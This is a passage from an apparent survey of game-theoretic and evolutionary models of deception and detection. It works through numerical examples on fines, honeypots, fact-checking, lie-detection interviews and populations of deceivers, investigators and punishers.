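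0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7,

before whatever it spent on hiding. Checks and fines together leave this deceiver better off than it would be with neither. It does nearly as well as an honest claimant, who expects 8.5 if a wrongful flag also brings the fine.

All of this gain comes from the check, and the fine reduces it by 2. The gain also depends on well-hidden deceivers being rare. If they replaced ordinary deceivers and made up more than about 5.5 per cent of all claimants, a pass would no longer raise trust above 90 per cent, and the deals would stop. The example also fixes the share of deceivers at 30 per cent, although ordinary deceivers would lose money under the strong check and so would have good reason to leave.

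### When ordinary deceivers can come and go

If the share of deceivers can change, the fine itself can help the well-hidden deceiver. Consider first the weak check with no fine, where deceiving costs 1. If partners dealt with everyone who passed, an ordinary deceiver would earn 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, so more deceivers would arrive and a pass would soon be too unreliable for partners to act on. If partners never dealt, deceivers would leave and a pass would become trustworthy again. The share of deceivers is stable at about 21 per cent of claimants. Partners then have exactly 90 per cent trust in a claimant who passes, and they deal with a quarter of those who pass, which is just enough for ordinary deceivers to break even.

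A fine makes deceiving less attractive, so partners can deal more often before ordinary deceivers start to profit.

| Fine | Partners deal after a pass | Ordinary deceiver earns | Well-hidden deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 55% | 0 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 100% | −9 | 6 |

Up to a fine of 5, each extra unit raises the well-hidden deceiver's earnings by 1.25. The increase per unit equals the difference between the two detection probabilities divided by the ordinary deceiver's chance of passing, here 0.5/0.4. The well-hidden deceiver gains because it is rarely fined but benefits fully from the extra trust. Above 5, ordinary deceivers leave, extra trust no longer leads to more deals, and raising the fine only lowers the well-hidden deceiver's earnings. It still earns more with any fine below 67.5 than with no fine.

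When the fine is fixed, any such mechanism must bring a benefit larger than the expected fine. This one does in the calculation, where at a fine of 2 the extra deals bring in 2.7 and the expected fine is 0.2. The calculation assumes that partners adjust their trust to how tempting deception is, as clients did in Cardak and colleagues' experiment when advisers faced a large fine.

### A deceiver who prefers a better detector

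In the example of the two checks, partners ignored the weak check and acted on the strong one. A similar switch explains why a deceiver in Pawlick and colleagues' model sometimes does better against a more accurate detector.

A sender knows which of two things is true and reports one of them. A detector raises an alarm after some lies and, less often, after some true reports. The receiver sees the report and any alarm, then guesses which thing is true. The receiver wants to guess correctly, the sender wants the guess to be wrong, and the report matters to them only through its effect on the guess.

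The main application is to honeypots, with the network's defender as the deceiver. Each system is either real or a honeypot, and an intruder wants to attack real systems and withdraw from honeypots. Real systems normally look busy and honeypots look idle. The defender can disguise a honeypot by faking traffic and mouse movements, or a real system by cutting its visible activity. The intruder may notice the disguise, for instance because all the traffic comes from one automated source.

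How the intruder uses this evidence depends on how common honeypots are. Pawlick and colleagues distinguish five ranges, and give boundaries for a detector that notices 90 per cent of disguises and raises a false alarm on 30 per cent of undisguised systems:

- When honeypots make up less than 9 per cent of systems, the intruder attacks everything. The defender may make all systems look busy or all look idle, with the same result.
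- Between 9 and 19 per cent, the intruder still attacks everything, and the defender makes every system look busy. An alarm makes a honeypot more likely, but not likely enough to put the intruder off.
- Between 19 and 67 per cent, the intruder uses the evidence and both sides randomise.
- Above 67 per cent, the intruder withdraws from everything. This part contains the remaining two ranges, which again differ only in how the defender can make the systems look.

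When 28 per cent of systems are honeypots, for example, the defender disguises about half of the honeypots and 9 per cent of the real systems. The intruder believes what it sees if no alarm goes off and usually assumes the opposite if one does.

Now suppose that only 10 per cent of systems are honeypots, and that the defender loses 20 when a real system is attacked and gains 5 in useful information when a honeypot is attacked. With the detector just described, the intruder attacks everything, and the defender loses 17.5 on average. If the intruder instead has a better detector, which detects 95 per cent of disguises and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of undisguised systems, the evidence is good enough to act on. The intruder then attacks only about 90 per cent of real systems, and the defender's average loss falls to about 16.2.

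A real system disguised as an idle honeypot shows where the improvement comes from. The intruder would attack it even without an alarm when using the poorer detector, but leaves it alone when the better detector raises no alarm. The better detector catches more disguises, but the few it misses now prevent an attack.

Pawlick and colleagues find the same pattern with their own payoffs and three detectors. When 10 per cent of systems are honeypots, the defender does best against the most accurate detector, but at 40 per cent it does best against the least accurate. This result holds only if failing to protect a real system hurts the defender much more than failing to lure an intruder into a honeypot. The model has no fine, so the result concerns only detection.

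### Detectors that encourage true reports

Detectors of the same overall quality can lead to very different amounts of lying. One detector might catch 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 30 per cent of true reports, while another catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent, so the gap between the two rates is 60 points for both. If the receiver cares equally about both kinds of mistake and neither possibility is too unlikely at the outset, Pawlick and colleagues' formulas imply that 75 per cent of reports are true with the first detector, which raises more alarms, and only 25 per cent with the second.

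The result depends on which signal leaves the receiver unsure. With the detector that raises more alarms, a true report is seven times as likely as a lie to escape an alarm. Silence is therefore strong evidence that a report is true, and the receiver is unsure only after an alarm. For the receiver to be unsure, half of the alarms must come from lies and half from true reports. A lie is three times as likely as a true report to set off an alarm, so there must be three true reports for every lie.

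With the more cautious detector, an alarm is stronger evidence than silence, and the receiver is unsure after silence. A true report is three times as likely as a lie to raise no alarm, so silence leaves the receiver unsure only if lies are three times as common as true reports.

A receiver can get more true reports without becoming better informed. The receiver guesses correctly 75 per cent of the time in both cases, because a receiver who knows that most reports are false can often learn the truth by reversing them. A detector that catches 80 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 20 per cent of true reports would raise the share of correct guesses to 80 per cent. In numerical experiments, Pawlick and colleagues also found that detectors with equal error rates perform better, though they leave a formal proof to later work.

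### Lying more as detection improves

A sender who can commit to a rate of lying has another way to exploit the credibility that a detector creates. Min and Ederer illustrate this with politicians who always want a war and voters who want one only when it would benefit them. The politicians say whether the war would be good or bad, and fact-checkers flag some of their lies but never flag a true statement.

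Suppose the war has a one-in-three chance of being good, and voters support it if they think it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without fact-checking, the politicians do best to call the war good whenever it is good and half the time when it is bad. Half of their claims that the war is good are then true, which is just enough to persuade voters.

If fact-checkers start to flag 20 per cent of lies, an unflagged claim becomes more believable. The politicians use up this extra credibility by lying more. The table applies Min and Ederer's formulas to this case.

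| Lies that fact-checkers flag | Lying about a bad war | Lying about a good war | Chance of war | Voters choose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 40% | 83% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 94% | 62.5% | 50% | 83% |

Until half of all lies are flagged, better detection changes neither the number of lies that get through nor either side's payoff. Past that point, the politicians can't lie any more often about a bad war, so better detection helps voters. The politicians also begin to call a good war bad. This is safe for them because a flag on that lie proves that the war is good, and at the politicians' chosen rates of lying, voters also support the war after an unflagged "bad".

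The politicians in this model never gain from better detection, but they can gain from it if their promises are less reliable. Min and Ederer consider a sender whose commitment holds only with some probability. Suppose the politicians' commitment holds a third of the time and they otherwise say whatever suits them. Even if they promise complete honesty, an unchecked claim that the war is good is true only 43 per cent of the time, so voters reject it.

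When fact-checkers flag just under 25 per cent of lies, an unflagged claim is slightly less likely to be true than false, so politicians do best by calling a good war bad and getting caught. War happens about 8 per cent of the time, and voters choose correctly about 75 per cent of the time. When fact-checkers flag 25 per cent of lies, an unflagged claim is as likely to be true as false, and voters accept it. War then happens 67 per cent of the time, and voters choose correctly only 67 per cent of the time.

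This jump has the same cause as the deals in the opening example. A slightly better check makes the claims that pass it just credible enough to be believed, including the lies it misses. Here an ordinary deceiver gains instead of an unusually well-hidden one, and voters end up worse off. Further improvements make no difference until the check flags more than half of all lies, after which voters benefit.

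Several details of the model affect these results. Min and Ederer note that an aversion to lying would largely work against their effect. Occasional false alarms lead voters to reject some true claims, which hurts the politicians without helping the voters. If politicians could say that the war "may be good or bad", fact-checkers could never flag the statement as false. Politicians could then make that statement at whatever rate kept voters persuaded, and fact-checking would have no effect, however accurate it was.

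### When weak detection is enough for honesty

*Lies and consequences* finds that full honesty is possible with weak detection, but this result depends on the sender and receiver partly agreeing about what should happen.

The risk of being caught is more likely to deter a sender whose interests are close to the receiver's. Suppose a sender wants the receiver's response to be 1 unit higher than the truth warrants, and its loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. It loses 1 if it is honest and nothing if it lies and is believed. If the receiver catches 20 per cent of lies and answers each of those with a response 3 units from what the sender wants, the sender loses 1.8 on average by lying, so it tells the truth. A sender who wanted the response to be 3 units higher would lose 9 by being honest, so the same risk wouldn't deter it.

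The receiver's unwelcome response acts as a fine, although no authority imposes one. It must be a response the receiver would choose after catching a lie. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because nobody lies in a fully honest equilibrium and the theory does not determine what the receiver should conclude if someone did.

Dziuda and Salas (2018), in *Communication with Detectable Deceit*, reach an intermediate result. As Min and Ederer describe the model, the two sides share no interests, so full honesty is impossible, but better detection does reduce lying.

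| Model | Do the two sides share interests? | Can the sender commit to a rate of lying? | Effect of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lies and consequences* | Partly | No | Even weak detection can allow full honesty |
| Dziuda and Salas | No | No | Less lying, but never full honesty |
| Min and Ederer | No | Yes | More lying, with no effect on payoffs while detection is weak |

Whether full honesty is possible depends on shared interests, because they limit what a sender gains from a successful lie. Min and Ederer treat commitment as the most important difference between their model and the other two. A sender who can commit to a certain rate of lying can raise that rate to offset any trust the detector adds. A sender who cannot make a believable promise lies whenever lying is worthwhile, and more detection makes fewer lies worthwhile.

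The comparison is imperfect because the two models without commitment are cheap-talk models, which tend to have many equilibria. Dziuda and Salas get a single informative prediction by restricting what receivers may believe after unexpected messages. *Lies and consequences* examines only whether a fully honest equilibrium exists, which would show that honesty is possible but not predict it.

The right assumption for a given deceiver isn't obvious. A company that publishes its reporting rules and follows them for years has something like commitment. A stranger sending one phishing email has no commitment and no interests in common with the recipient.

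### Investigating only the claims that matter

The detectors discussed so far work automatically. In Zhang and Zhu's model, the receiver decides whether to investigate, and does so only when the sender's report leaves real doubt.

In this model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1. The sender wants the receiver to overestimate it, by 0.125 in the numerical examples, but larger exaggerations reduce the sender's payoff more. When the true number is low, the sender exaggerates by a predictable amount, which the receiver can correct for. Near the top of the scale, the sender runs out of higher numbers to report, so it gives the same report for many different true numbers. Zhang and Zhu call this part of the scale the deceivable region.

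The more exaggeration costs, the smaller this region can be. At one level of cost, predictable exaggeration can't extend beyond 0.31. By Zhang and Zhu's formula, multiplying that cost by ten would move the limit to about 0.87.

In another of their examples, exaggeration has so little downside that every sender reports 1. The wording of the report still reveals whether the truth is above or below a quarter, and an investigation indicates which half of that range it lies in. If the evidence is right 90 per cent of the time, the receiver's average squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

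The investigation also helps the deceiver. This sender wants the receiver to overestimate only slightly, and without evidence the receiver's guess could be far above or below the sender's target. Before learning the true number, the sender expects to gain about as much from the investigation as the receiver does.

However, poor evidence can be worse than none. In this example, if the evidence is right less than 75 per cent of the time, a receiver who takes it at face value does worse than one who ignores it. The model has no fee for investigating, so Zhang and Zhu judge whether an investigation is worthwhile only by whether the evidence reduces the expected error.

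When each inspection reduces the receiver's payoff, the receiver has to choose which claims to check. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (Tam and Sadakane, 2022) identifies the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. In it, senders with the most favourable facts make precise, true claims. Those with the least favourable facts copy these claims, so the receiver inspects some of them at random. Senders in the middle make vague claims, which the receiver never inspects. An employer following this strategy would spot-check job applicants' exact statements about grades and past jobs, but would not check "I have relevant experience".

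Tam and Sadakane find that the receiver gains more from testing whether a claim is true than from uncovering the facts directly. Testing the claim gives applicants with good or middling records a reason to tell the truth, because a true claim passes.

### Checkable details and a penalty for obstruction

The model in *Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) combines a penalty with costly investigation. It is based on an interviewing method called the verifiability approach, in which interviewers ask for details they could check, such as the names of witnesses or places with cameras. Truthful people can supply these freely. Liars want to include details because detailed stories are more convincing, but each detail makes the story easier to disprove. Ioannidis and colleagues cite accuracy of about 70 per cent for this method, compared with about 54 per cent for judgements based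 on facial expressions and other nonverbal cues.

In the model, a suspect is either innocent or guilty. Innocent suspects always give a detailed account. Guilty suspects can invent details, which takes some mental effort, or stay vague. The judge convicts anyone who stays vague. After hearing a detailed account, the judge can acquit, convict or pay for a check. The check gives the right answer with a known probability, whether the suspect is innocent or guilty. If the check contradicts the account and the judge convicts, the suspect receives an extra penalty for obstructing the investigation.

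Suppose that 40 per cent of suspects are innocent and that the judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. Acquittal is worth 1 to a suspect, an ordinary conviction is worth 0, and inventing details reduces the suspect's payoff by 0.05. A correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge. A check is right 80 per cent of the time and reduces the judge's payoff by 0.1.

The next table follows from Ioannidis and colleagues' formulas. The last column adds a rare guilty suspect whom a check would catch only 10 per cent of the time. In the row without checks, checking costs the judge more than it is worth.

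| | Guilty suspects who invent details | Judge's response to details | Guilty suspect's average payoff | Well-hidden guilty suspect's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 67% | Acquits 5%, convicts the rest | 0 | 0 |
| Checks, no extra penalty | 100% | Checks all | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Checks, penalty of 0.1 | 100% | Checks all | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Checks, penalty of 0.2 | 29% | Checks 99%, acquits the rest | 0 | 0.83 |
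| Checks, penalty of 1 | 29% | Checks 59%, acquits the rest | 0 | 0.83 |

Without checks, the judge starts out leaning towards conviction and rarely believes anyone. When checks are affordable and every guilty suspect invents details, a passed check raises the judge's belief in a suspect's innocence from 40 to 73 per cent, which is enough for an acquittal. One guilty suspect in five passes by luck, which makes guilty suspects better off on average than they would be without checks, even with a penalty of 0.1 for exposure. This gain doesn't require unusual skill at hiding. The penalty reduces the gain, and a penalty of 0.2 removes it for everyone except well-hidden suspects.

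The judge's average payoff also rises, from 0.6 without checks to 0.7 when all guilty suspects lie and to about 0.83 when some of them stay vague. Innocent suspects benefit most, because without checks the judge convicts 95 per cent of them.

Guilty suspects hold back from inventing details under a condition that Ioannidis and colleagues call deterrence by verification. The condition requires that a guilty suspect expect to lose by inventing details if the judge is certain to check them. It is easier to meet when the check is more reliable, the penalty is harsher or lying takes more effort.

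Once the condition holds, a harsher penalty only leads to fewer checks, as in the inspection game. When the penalty rises from 0.2 to 1, guilty suspects still invent details 29 per cent of the time, and the well-hidden suspect's payoff stays at 0.83.

In the business-partner example, a fine raised the well-hidden deceiver's earnings because every claimant was checked and partners responded by dealing more often. Here the judge responds by checking less often, and the well-hidden suspect gains nothing further from the extra penalty. A penalty's effect on concealed deceivers depends on whether it leads people to trust a pass more often or to carry out fewer checks.

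More accurate checks continue to reduce lying after harsher penalties no longer do. If the check were right 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, guilty suspects would invent details about 17 per cent of the time instead of 29. Halving the cost of a check instead would lower the rate to about 22 per cent. The more accurate check also benefits the well-hidden suspect if that suspect's chance of being caught stays at 10 per cent. With a penalty of 1, the suspect's payoff would rise from 0.83 to about 0.84, because the judge checks less often when other guilty suspects are easier to catch.

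## How deceivers, investigators and honest agents balance in a population

A well-hidden deceiver can gain when other deceivers are easy to catch. In a population whose members copy whoever earns more, the easily caught deceivers compete with it, so anything that removes them may help it, even a change that also lowers its own payoff. Szolnoki and Perc (2014) modelled this competition between the two kinds of deceiver in *Costly hide and seek pays*.

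### Deceivers and their rivals

The model builds on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each does better by defecting. It has three strategies:

- Conditional cooperators cooperate unless they recognise the other player as a defector, in which case they defect too.
- Plain defectors always defect and do nothing to hide it. Conditional cooperators recognise them with a fixed probability.
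- Deceitful defectors also always defect, but they pay θ in every encounter to pass as cooperators, and the disguise never fails.

In the milder of the two versions that Szolnoki and Perc simulate, two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector who exploits a cooperator earns 1.3, and the cooperator loses 0.3. Two defectors earn nothing from each other. There is no fine, so when a cooperator recognises a plain defector, the defector only loses the chance to exploit that cooperator.

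Suppose everyone meets everyone and cooperators recognise every plain defector. Cooperators then beat plain defectors, because cooperators earn 1 from one another while plain defectors earn nothing. Deceitful defectors beat cooperators as long as θ is below 0.3, which is how much more a defector earns by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating. Plain defectors beat deceitful ones because θ is not deducted from their payoff. The next table gives the shares at which all three earn the same, calculated from the payoffs.

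| Cost of deceit (θ) | Cooperators | Plain defectors | Deceitful defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 83% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 67% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 33% | 51% |

Doubling the cost of deceit doubles the share of deceitful defectors. Plain defectors earn nothing here, so the other two strategies must also earn nothing on average. When deceit costs more, deceitful defectors need more cooperators to exploit before they break even. The extra cooperators also earn more from one another, so it takes more deceitful defectors to bring cooperators' average earnings back down to zero. Both groups therefore grow, and the share of plain defectors shrinks. Deceitful defectors become more common but still earn zero, as does every strategy in all three rows.

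A population in which everyone meets everyone would not stay at these shares. Under the replicator equation, it spirals away from them in widening cycles. Szolnoki and Perc therefore concentrate on a square grid, where each agent plays against its four neighbours and copies one of them from time to time. There the three strategies can coexist, and they chase one another across the grid in waves:

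1. Cooperators advance into areas full of plain defectors.
2. Deceitful defectors advance into the areas that cooperators have won.
3. Plain defectors advance into areas full of deceitful ones, where there is nobody to exploit and the cost of a disguise is wasted.

If cooperators recognise every plain defector, the share of deceitful defectors on the grid rises with the cost of deceit, as it does in the table. A higher cost slows the second step, which leaves more cooperators to drive out plain defectors, the only agents that displace deceitful ones. Once plain defectors have died out, a higher cost hurts deceitful defectors instead of helping them, and above a cost of about 0.4 only cooperators survive.

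Better detection of plain defectors may not help cooperators. With θ at 0.2, raising the detection probability from 80 to 100 per cent lowers the share of plain defectors at the balance point from 42 to 33 per cent. But the share of deceitful defectors rises from 39 to 51 per cent, and the share of cooperators falls from 19 to 15 per cent. In Szolnoki and Perc's simulations on the grid, the share of cooperators hardly changes as detection improves, because deceitful defectors replace plain ones.

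In the harsher version, a defector earns 1.7 from a cooperator, who loses 0.7. Without deceitful defectors, cooperators take over the grid once they recognise more than about 52 per cent of plain defectors. With deceitful defectors present and θ not too high, cooperators take over if their detection rate is slightly above that threshold, but not if it is far above it. At the lower rate, plain defectors still go unrecognised often enough to outcompete the deceitful ones, who die out first, and cooperators can then beat the plain defectors. At the higher rate, defectors gain more from a disguise than they give up for it, and all three strategies persist.

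These results depend on the disguise always working. Szolnoki and Perc point out that if cooperators could see through it, the disguise would only lower deceivers' payoffs.

### Deceit that wears out

The strategies come from an earlier model in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013), in which disguises sometimes fail. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.5 and raises the partner's by 1.5, that cooperators mistakenly help plain defectors 20 per cent of the time, and that using a disguise lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.1. In a population of cooperators, each cooperator earns 1 per encounter, while a plain defector would earn 0.3. A deceiver whose disguise works 80 per cent of the time would receive help in 84 per cent of encounters and earn 1.16, so deceivers spread.

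Once the cooperators are gone, each deceiver loses 0.1 per encounter on a useless disguise, so plain defectors, who lose nothing, take over. If the disguise worked only half the time, a deceiver among cooperators would earn 0.8, too little to spread.

Deceivers can persist only if deceit becomes harder as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson consider a case in which the success rate of a disguise equals the share of the population that isn't deceiving. With the payoffs above, cooperators and deceivers then settle at half the population each. If the payoff deducted for a disguise rises to 0.2, the share of deceivers falls to about 32 per cent. This mix contains no plain defectors, so a larger deduction removes no rivals of the deceivers and only makes deceit less attractive. If the deduction is less than 0.05, no stable mix exists. Deceivers displace all the cooperators, and plain defectors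 then displace the deceivers.

McNally and Jackson also looked for a link between cooperation and deception in 24 species of non-human primates. They scored each species from 0 to 3 according to whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to raise the young of others. Species with higher scores had more reported cases of deception, even after allowing for brain structure and for how much researchers had studied each species. But the reports are mostly anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson treat the result as initial support for their theory.

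Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, derive a general condition for honest cooperation to survive. In their model, agents can develop a costly mental sophistication that sometimes lets them deceive less sophisticated opponents. To find the effective cost of deception, they divide the cost of each level of sophistication by its chance of deceiving the least sophisticated agents, then take the lowest result. If a moderate level costs 1 and works 20 per cent of the time, while a high level costs 2 and works half the time, the ratios are 5 and 4, so the effective cost is 4.

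An efficient outcome, one that gives the players the largest total payoff, is stable only if the gain from deviating is no larger than the effective cost of deception. That effective cost depends on how often deception works, because a deceiver always bears the cost of its sophistication but gains only when it succeeds. The threshold in Szolnoki and Perc's model with random encounters fits the same rule. Deceit always works in that model, so its effective cost is just θ, and cooperators can resist it only if θ is at least 0.3.

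The severity of punishment doesn't appear in Heller and Mohlin's condition. Honest agents need some way to leave a deviator worse off, but a would-be deceiver learns whether its deception has worked before it acts, and can behave honestly if it hasn't. Because it can always avoid the punishment this way, a harsher one wouldn't deter it any further. Making deception fail more often would raise its effective cost, provided that the change affected the method of deception with the lowest effective cost.

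### Interrogators and punishers

Neither model lets honest agents choose whether to police others. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) gives them that choice in a public goods game, where a common pool represents shared knowledge. Five agents from a population of 100 play at a time. Each may contribute 1 to the pool, and the game triples the contributions and divides them equally among the players. Agents can also stay out and take a small fixed payoff.

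Defectors openly contribute nothing. Deceivers also contribute nothing but pretend to, at a cost with two parts:

- Mental load is the number of agents to convince, multiplied by the level of distrust and by the deceiver's lack of communicative skill. Distrust equals the share of open defectors in the population.
- Leakage is the number of interrogators, multiplied by the deceiver's lack of skill and by the penalty for deception.

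Suppose a population has 20 defectors, 10 agents who stay out and 70 who contribute or appear to, including 10 interrogators. At the standard values of 0.5 for skill and 0.8 for the penalty, the load is 70 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 7 and the leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. The model scales their sum of 11 down to about 0.44 for a single game. The deceiver saves a contribution of 1, so deceit is more profitable than contributing. Because deceivers pass for cooperators, they don't add to distrust, and a population is therefore easier to deceive when all its free-riders hide than when they free-ride openly.

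Interrogators look for deceivers but ignore open defectors, while punishers target open defectors but ignore deceivers. Pool punishers give up a fixed amount of their payoff in advance, like citizens funding a police force. Peer punishers give up some for each defector they punish. Sarkadi and colleagues also tried agents who combine interrogation with one kind of punishment. The table gives the average shares of the population when agents always copy a better strategy. The remaining agents stayed out of the game.

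| Who polices the population | Contributors of all kinds | Free-riders of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher, no deceivers present | 99% | 0% |
| Both kinds of punisher, deceivers present | 19.5% | 61.8% |
| Interrogators and separate pool punishers | 18.7% | 59.4% |
| Interrogators and separate peer punishers | 20.3% | 59.9% |
| Combined interrogators and pool punishers | 13.4% | 60.2% |
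| Combined interrogators and peer punishers | 77.0% | 15.9% |

Only the combination of interrogation and peer punishment restored cooperation. The payoffs suggest this is because a population of only peer punishers has no defence against deceivers, and one of only interrogators has none against open defectors. Among 99 agents who both interrogate and punish, a deceiver or an open defector would save 1, but the deceiver would lose about 1.6 and the open defector about 2.8.

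Pool punishers who also interrogate can hurt free-riders just as much, but each pays a fee of 0.7 per game even when there is nobody to punish. Ordinary cooperators avoid the fee and earn more, so agents stop policing and free-riders return.

The success of the combined peer arrangement is fragile. When imitation was slightly less strict, so that agents did not always copy the better strategy, contributors made up only 27.8 per cent of the population and free-riders 49.3 per cent. One possible reason is that combined agents and ordinary cooperators do almost equally well. By the published payoffs, a lone cooperator among 99 combined agents gets about 0.0002 less than they do, so agents who always recognise the better strategy never copy it, but agents who make mistakes over small differences sometimes will. Once there are two cooperators, they do better than the combined agents because they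 lose none of their payoff to interrogation, and the policing starts to break down.

Raising the penalty for deception reduced the number of deceivers wherever somebody could impose it. Higher penalties did not increase cooperation overall when interrogators and punishers were separate. Cooperation rose readily with combined peer punishers, but with combined pool punishers it began to improve only when the penalty exceeded 800, a thousand times its standard value.

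The penalty matters less to skilled deceivers, since the model multiplies it by their lack of skill. Among the 99 combined peer punishers, a deceiver with a skill of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would lose 0.96 but still come out slightly ahead. Doubling the penalty would deter that deceiver again. At a skill of 1, no penalty has an effect, and Sarkadi and colleagues found that deception took over even with combined peer punishers present.

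### Agents who never change strategy

Agents in that model police deception only while they find it worthwhile. Song and colleagues tested how the Deceiver's Game changes if some agents keep to one honest strategy regardless of its payoff. They interpret these committed agents as AI systems deployed against deception, although the model gives them no special abilities. The simulations used a θ of 0.4 and no exposure penalty, conditions under which the three strategies normally cycle.

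Committed truth-tellers made deception more common among the other agents, because deceivers always had somebody to exploit. Committed investigators made truth-telling more common. Each effect peaked at a particular share of committed agents. The table gives that share and the size of the effect at its peak.

| Pattern of contact | Committed truth-tellers | Resulting deceivers | Committed investigators | Resulting truth-tellers |
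|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free network | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Everyone meets everyone | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

In a scale-free network, a few agents have very many contacts. The peak is the worst result for committed truth-tellers.

When everyone meets everyone, the peaks fall at 30 per cent truth-tellers and 20 per cent investigators, which are exactly the shares of those strategies at the balance point. Up to 30 per cent, committed truth-tellers mostly replace agents who would have told the truth anyway, and deceivers stay at about half the population on average. Beyond 30 per cent, there are always so many truth-tellers that investigators, who lose 0.25 to each of them, earn less than deceivers. Investigators disappear, and every agent who is free to change becomes a deceiver.

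When committed investigators make up more than 20 per cent of the population, deceiving always earns less than telling the truth, so deceivers disappear. The investigators who are free to change strategy then have nobody left to expose, and they become truth-tellers.

This also explains the decline after the peak. The share of agents who can become deceivers falls from 70 to 60 per cent as the share of committed truth-tellers rises from 30 to 40 per cent. Song and colleagues describe their percentages as shares of the agents who are free to change, but by that definition the figures for this population should remain close to 100 per cent. The reported 70.0 and 80.0 per cent fit much better as shares of the whole population. If that is what they are, the decline partly reflects the shrinking number of agents who can still change.

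On the grid, Song and colleagues trace the peaks to changes in the cycle. With few committed agents, all three strategies keep rising and falling. At the peak, one of them stays close to extinction for long periods, which lets the strategy that benefits dominate. With still more committed agents, further strategies disappear and the population hardly changes.

The results on scale-free networks are harder to explain. The effect peaks when 1 or 2 per cent of agents are committed, falls, then rises to a second, weaker peak at around 30 per cent. The first fall comes too early to be caused by a shrinking pool of other agents. Since payoffs add up over contacts, well-connected agents have the most to win or lose, and the result may depend on whether any of the 9 or 18 committed agents are among them. Song and colleagues placed committed agents at random and left targeted placement to later work.

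Like an inspector who keeps to an announced rate of checking, committed investigators don't cut back when deception becomes rare, so an ordinary fine should deter again. If everyone meets everyone, the payoffs imply that committed investigators eliminate deception once their share of the population exceeds

(β − θ) / (d(β + F)).

With perfect detection and no fine, this gives a requirement of 20 per cent. A fine of 0.1 would lower it to about 17 per cent. The exposure term at ε = 0.4 would raise it to about 23 per cent, because at this θ the term adds to the deceiver's payoff.

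Better concealment raises the share of investigators required. With no fine, the share rises to 25 per cent if checks succeed 80 per cent of the time and to 40 per cent if they succeed half the time. If checks succeed less than 20 per cent of the time, no number of investigators is enough. The costs and payoffs in the simulations are fixed, so deceivers cannot respond to many investigators by spending more on concealment.

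### Sudden changes on a grid

Investigators who can change strategy may also respond abruptly to small changes in costs. *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (Perc, Donnay and Helbing, 2013) puts the inspection game on a grid and adds ordinary people, who neither break the rule nor inspect. Criminals gain at the expense of ordinary people, and the payoffs between criminals and inspectors are the same as in the basic game.

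In the two-strategy version with random encounters, crime rises smoothly with the cost of inspection, but on the grid it can change suddenly. The next table shows the outcome when the reward is half the fine and the gain from crime is a fifth of the fine.

| Cost of inspection as a share of the fine | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.56 | Criminals, inspectors and ordinary people coexist in cycles |
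| About 0.56 to 0.61 | Inspectors take over |
| Above about 0.61 | Criminals take over |

Within the first range, the cost of inspection has almost no effect on how common each strategy is. Around 0.61, the outcome depends on how long the inspectors last. Ordinary people displace inspectors because they avoid the cost of inspecting, while criminals displace ordinary people. If a large enough cluster of inspectors survives until criminals have eliminated the ordinary people, the inspectors then defeat the criminals; otherwise, the criminals win.

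Raising the fine can bring crime back in this model. Outcomes depend on the size of each amount relative to the fine, so a higher fine has the same effect as lower inspection costs and a smaller temptation. Suppose inspection costs 0.59 of the fine, so inspectors have taken over. If the fine doubles and the reward stays at half the fine, inspection costs about 0.3 of the fine and the gain from crime is a tenth of it. Perc and colleagues' results for low costs and low temptation suggest that the cycles would then return, with both ordinary people and criminals present. If inspection had initially cost 0.65 of the fine, criminals would have been in control, and the same increase would have reduced crime.

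A greater temptation to commit crime can make crime less common. As the gain from crime rises, criminals displace ordinary people faster. This leaves criminals with fewer victims and inspectors with fewer ordinary people to displace them. Crime therefore drops sharply near the point where ordinary people die out. After that, any further increase in temptation makes crime more common.

The cycles persist if a few agents have distant contacts, but the swings grow larger. When Perc and colleagues rewired between 5 and 10 per cent of the links at random, the swings became so large that two of the strategies died out. Only ordinary people survived at one combination of costs, and only criminals at another.

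*A double-edged sword*, a follow-up study by Perc and Szolnoki (2015), found that higher rewards help inspectors only up to a point. Beyond that point, ordinary people appear and become more common as the reward rises, although they never receive any of it. The same indirect effect appears in the Deceiver's Game, where helping one strategy benefits the strategy that displaces it.

Perc and Szolnoki also let inspectors choose between mild, moderate and full punishment, with payoff deductions and rewards that match the severity. Mild punishers can undermine stricter ones by leaving them to do the work that reduces payoffs most. In one simulation with a low temptation, moderate punishers could have eliminated crime, but mild punishers displaced them and criminals made up about 46 per cent of the population. At a somewhat higher temptation, both kinds of punisher survived and criminals made up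 about 27 per cent.

### Who adapts faster

The side that adapts more slowly may have an advantage. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, studied senders who try to mislead receivers about a coin toss. Players on both sides copy more successful peers in the same role, and are more likely to do so when the difference in payoff is larger. The game has no investigators and lying carries no penalty, but receivers can disbelieve what they hear.

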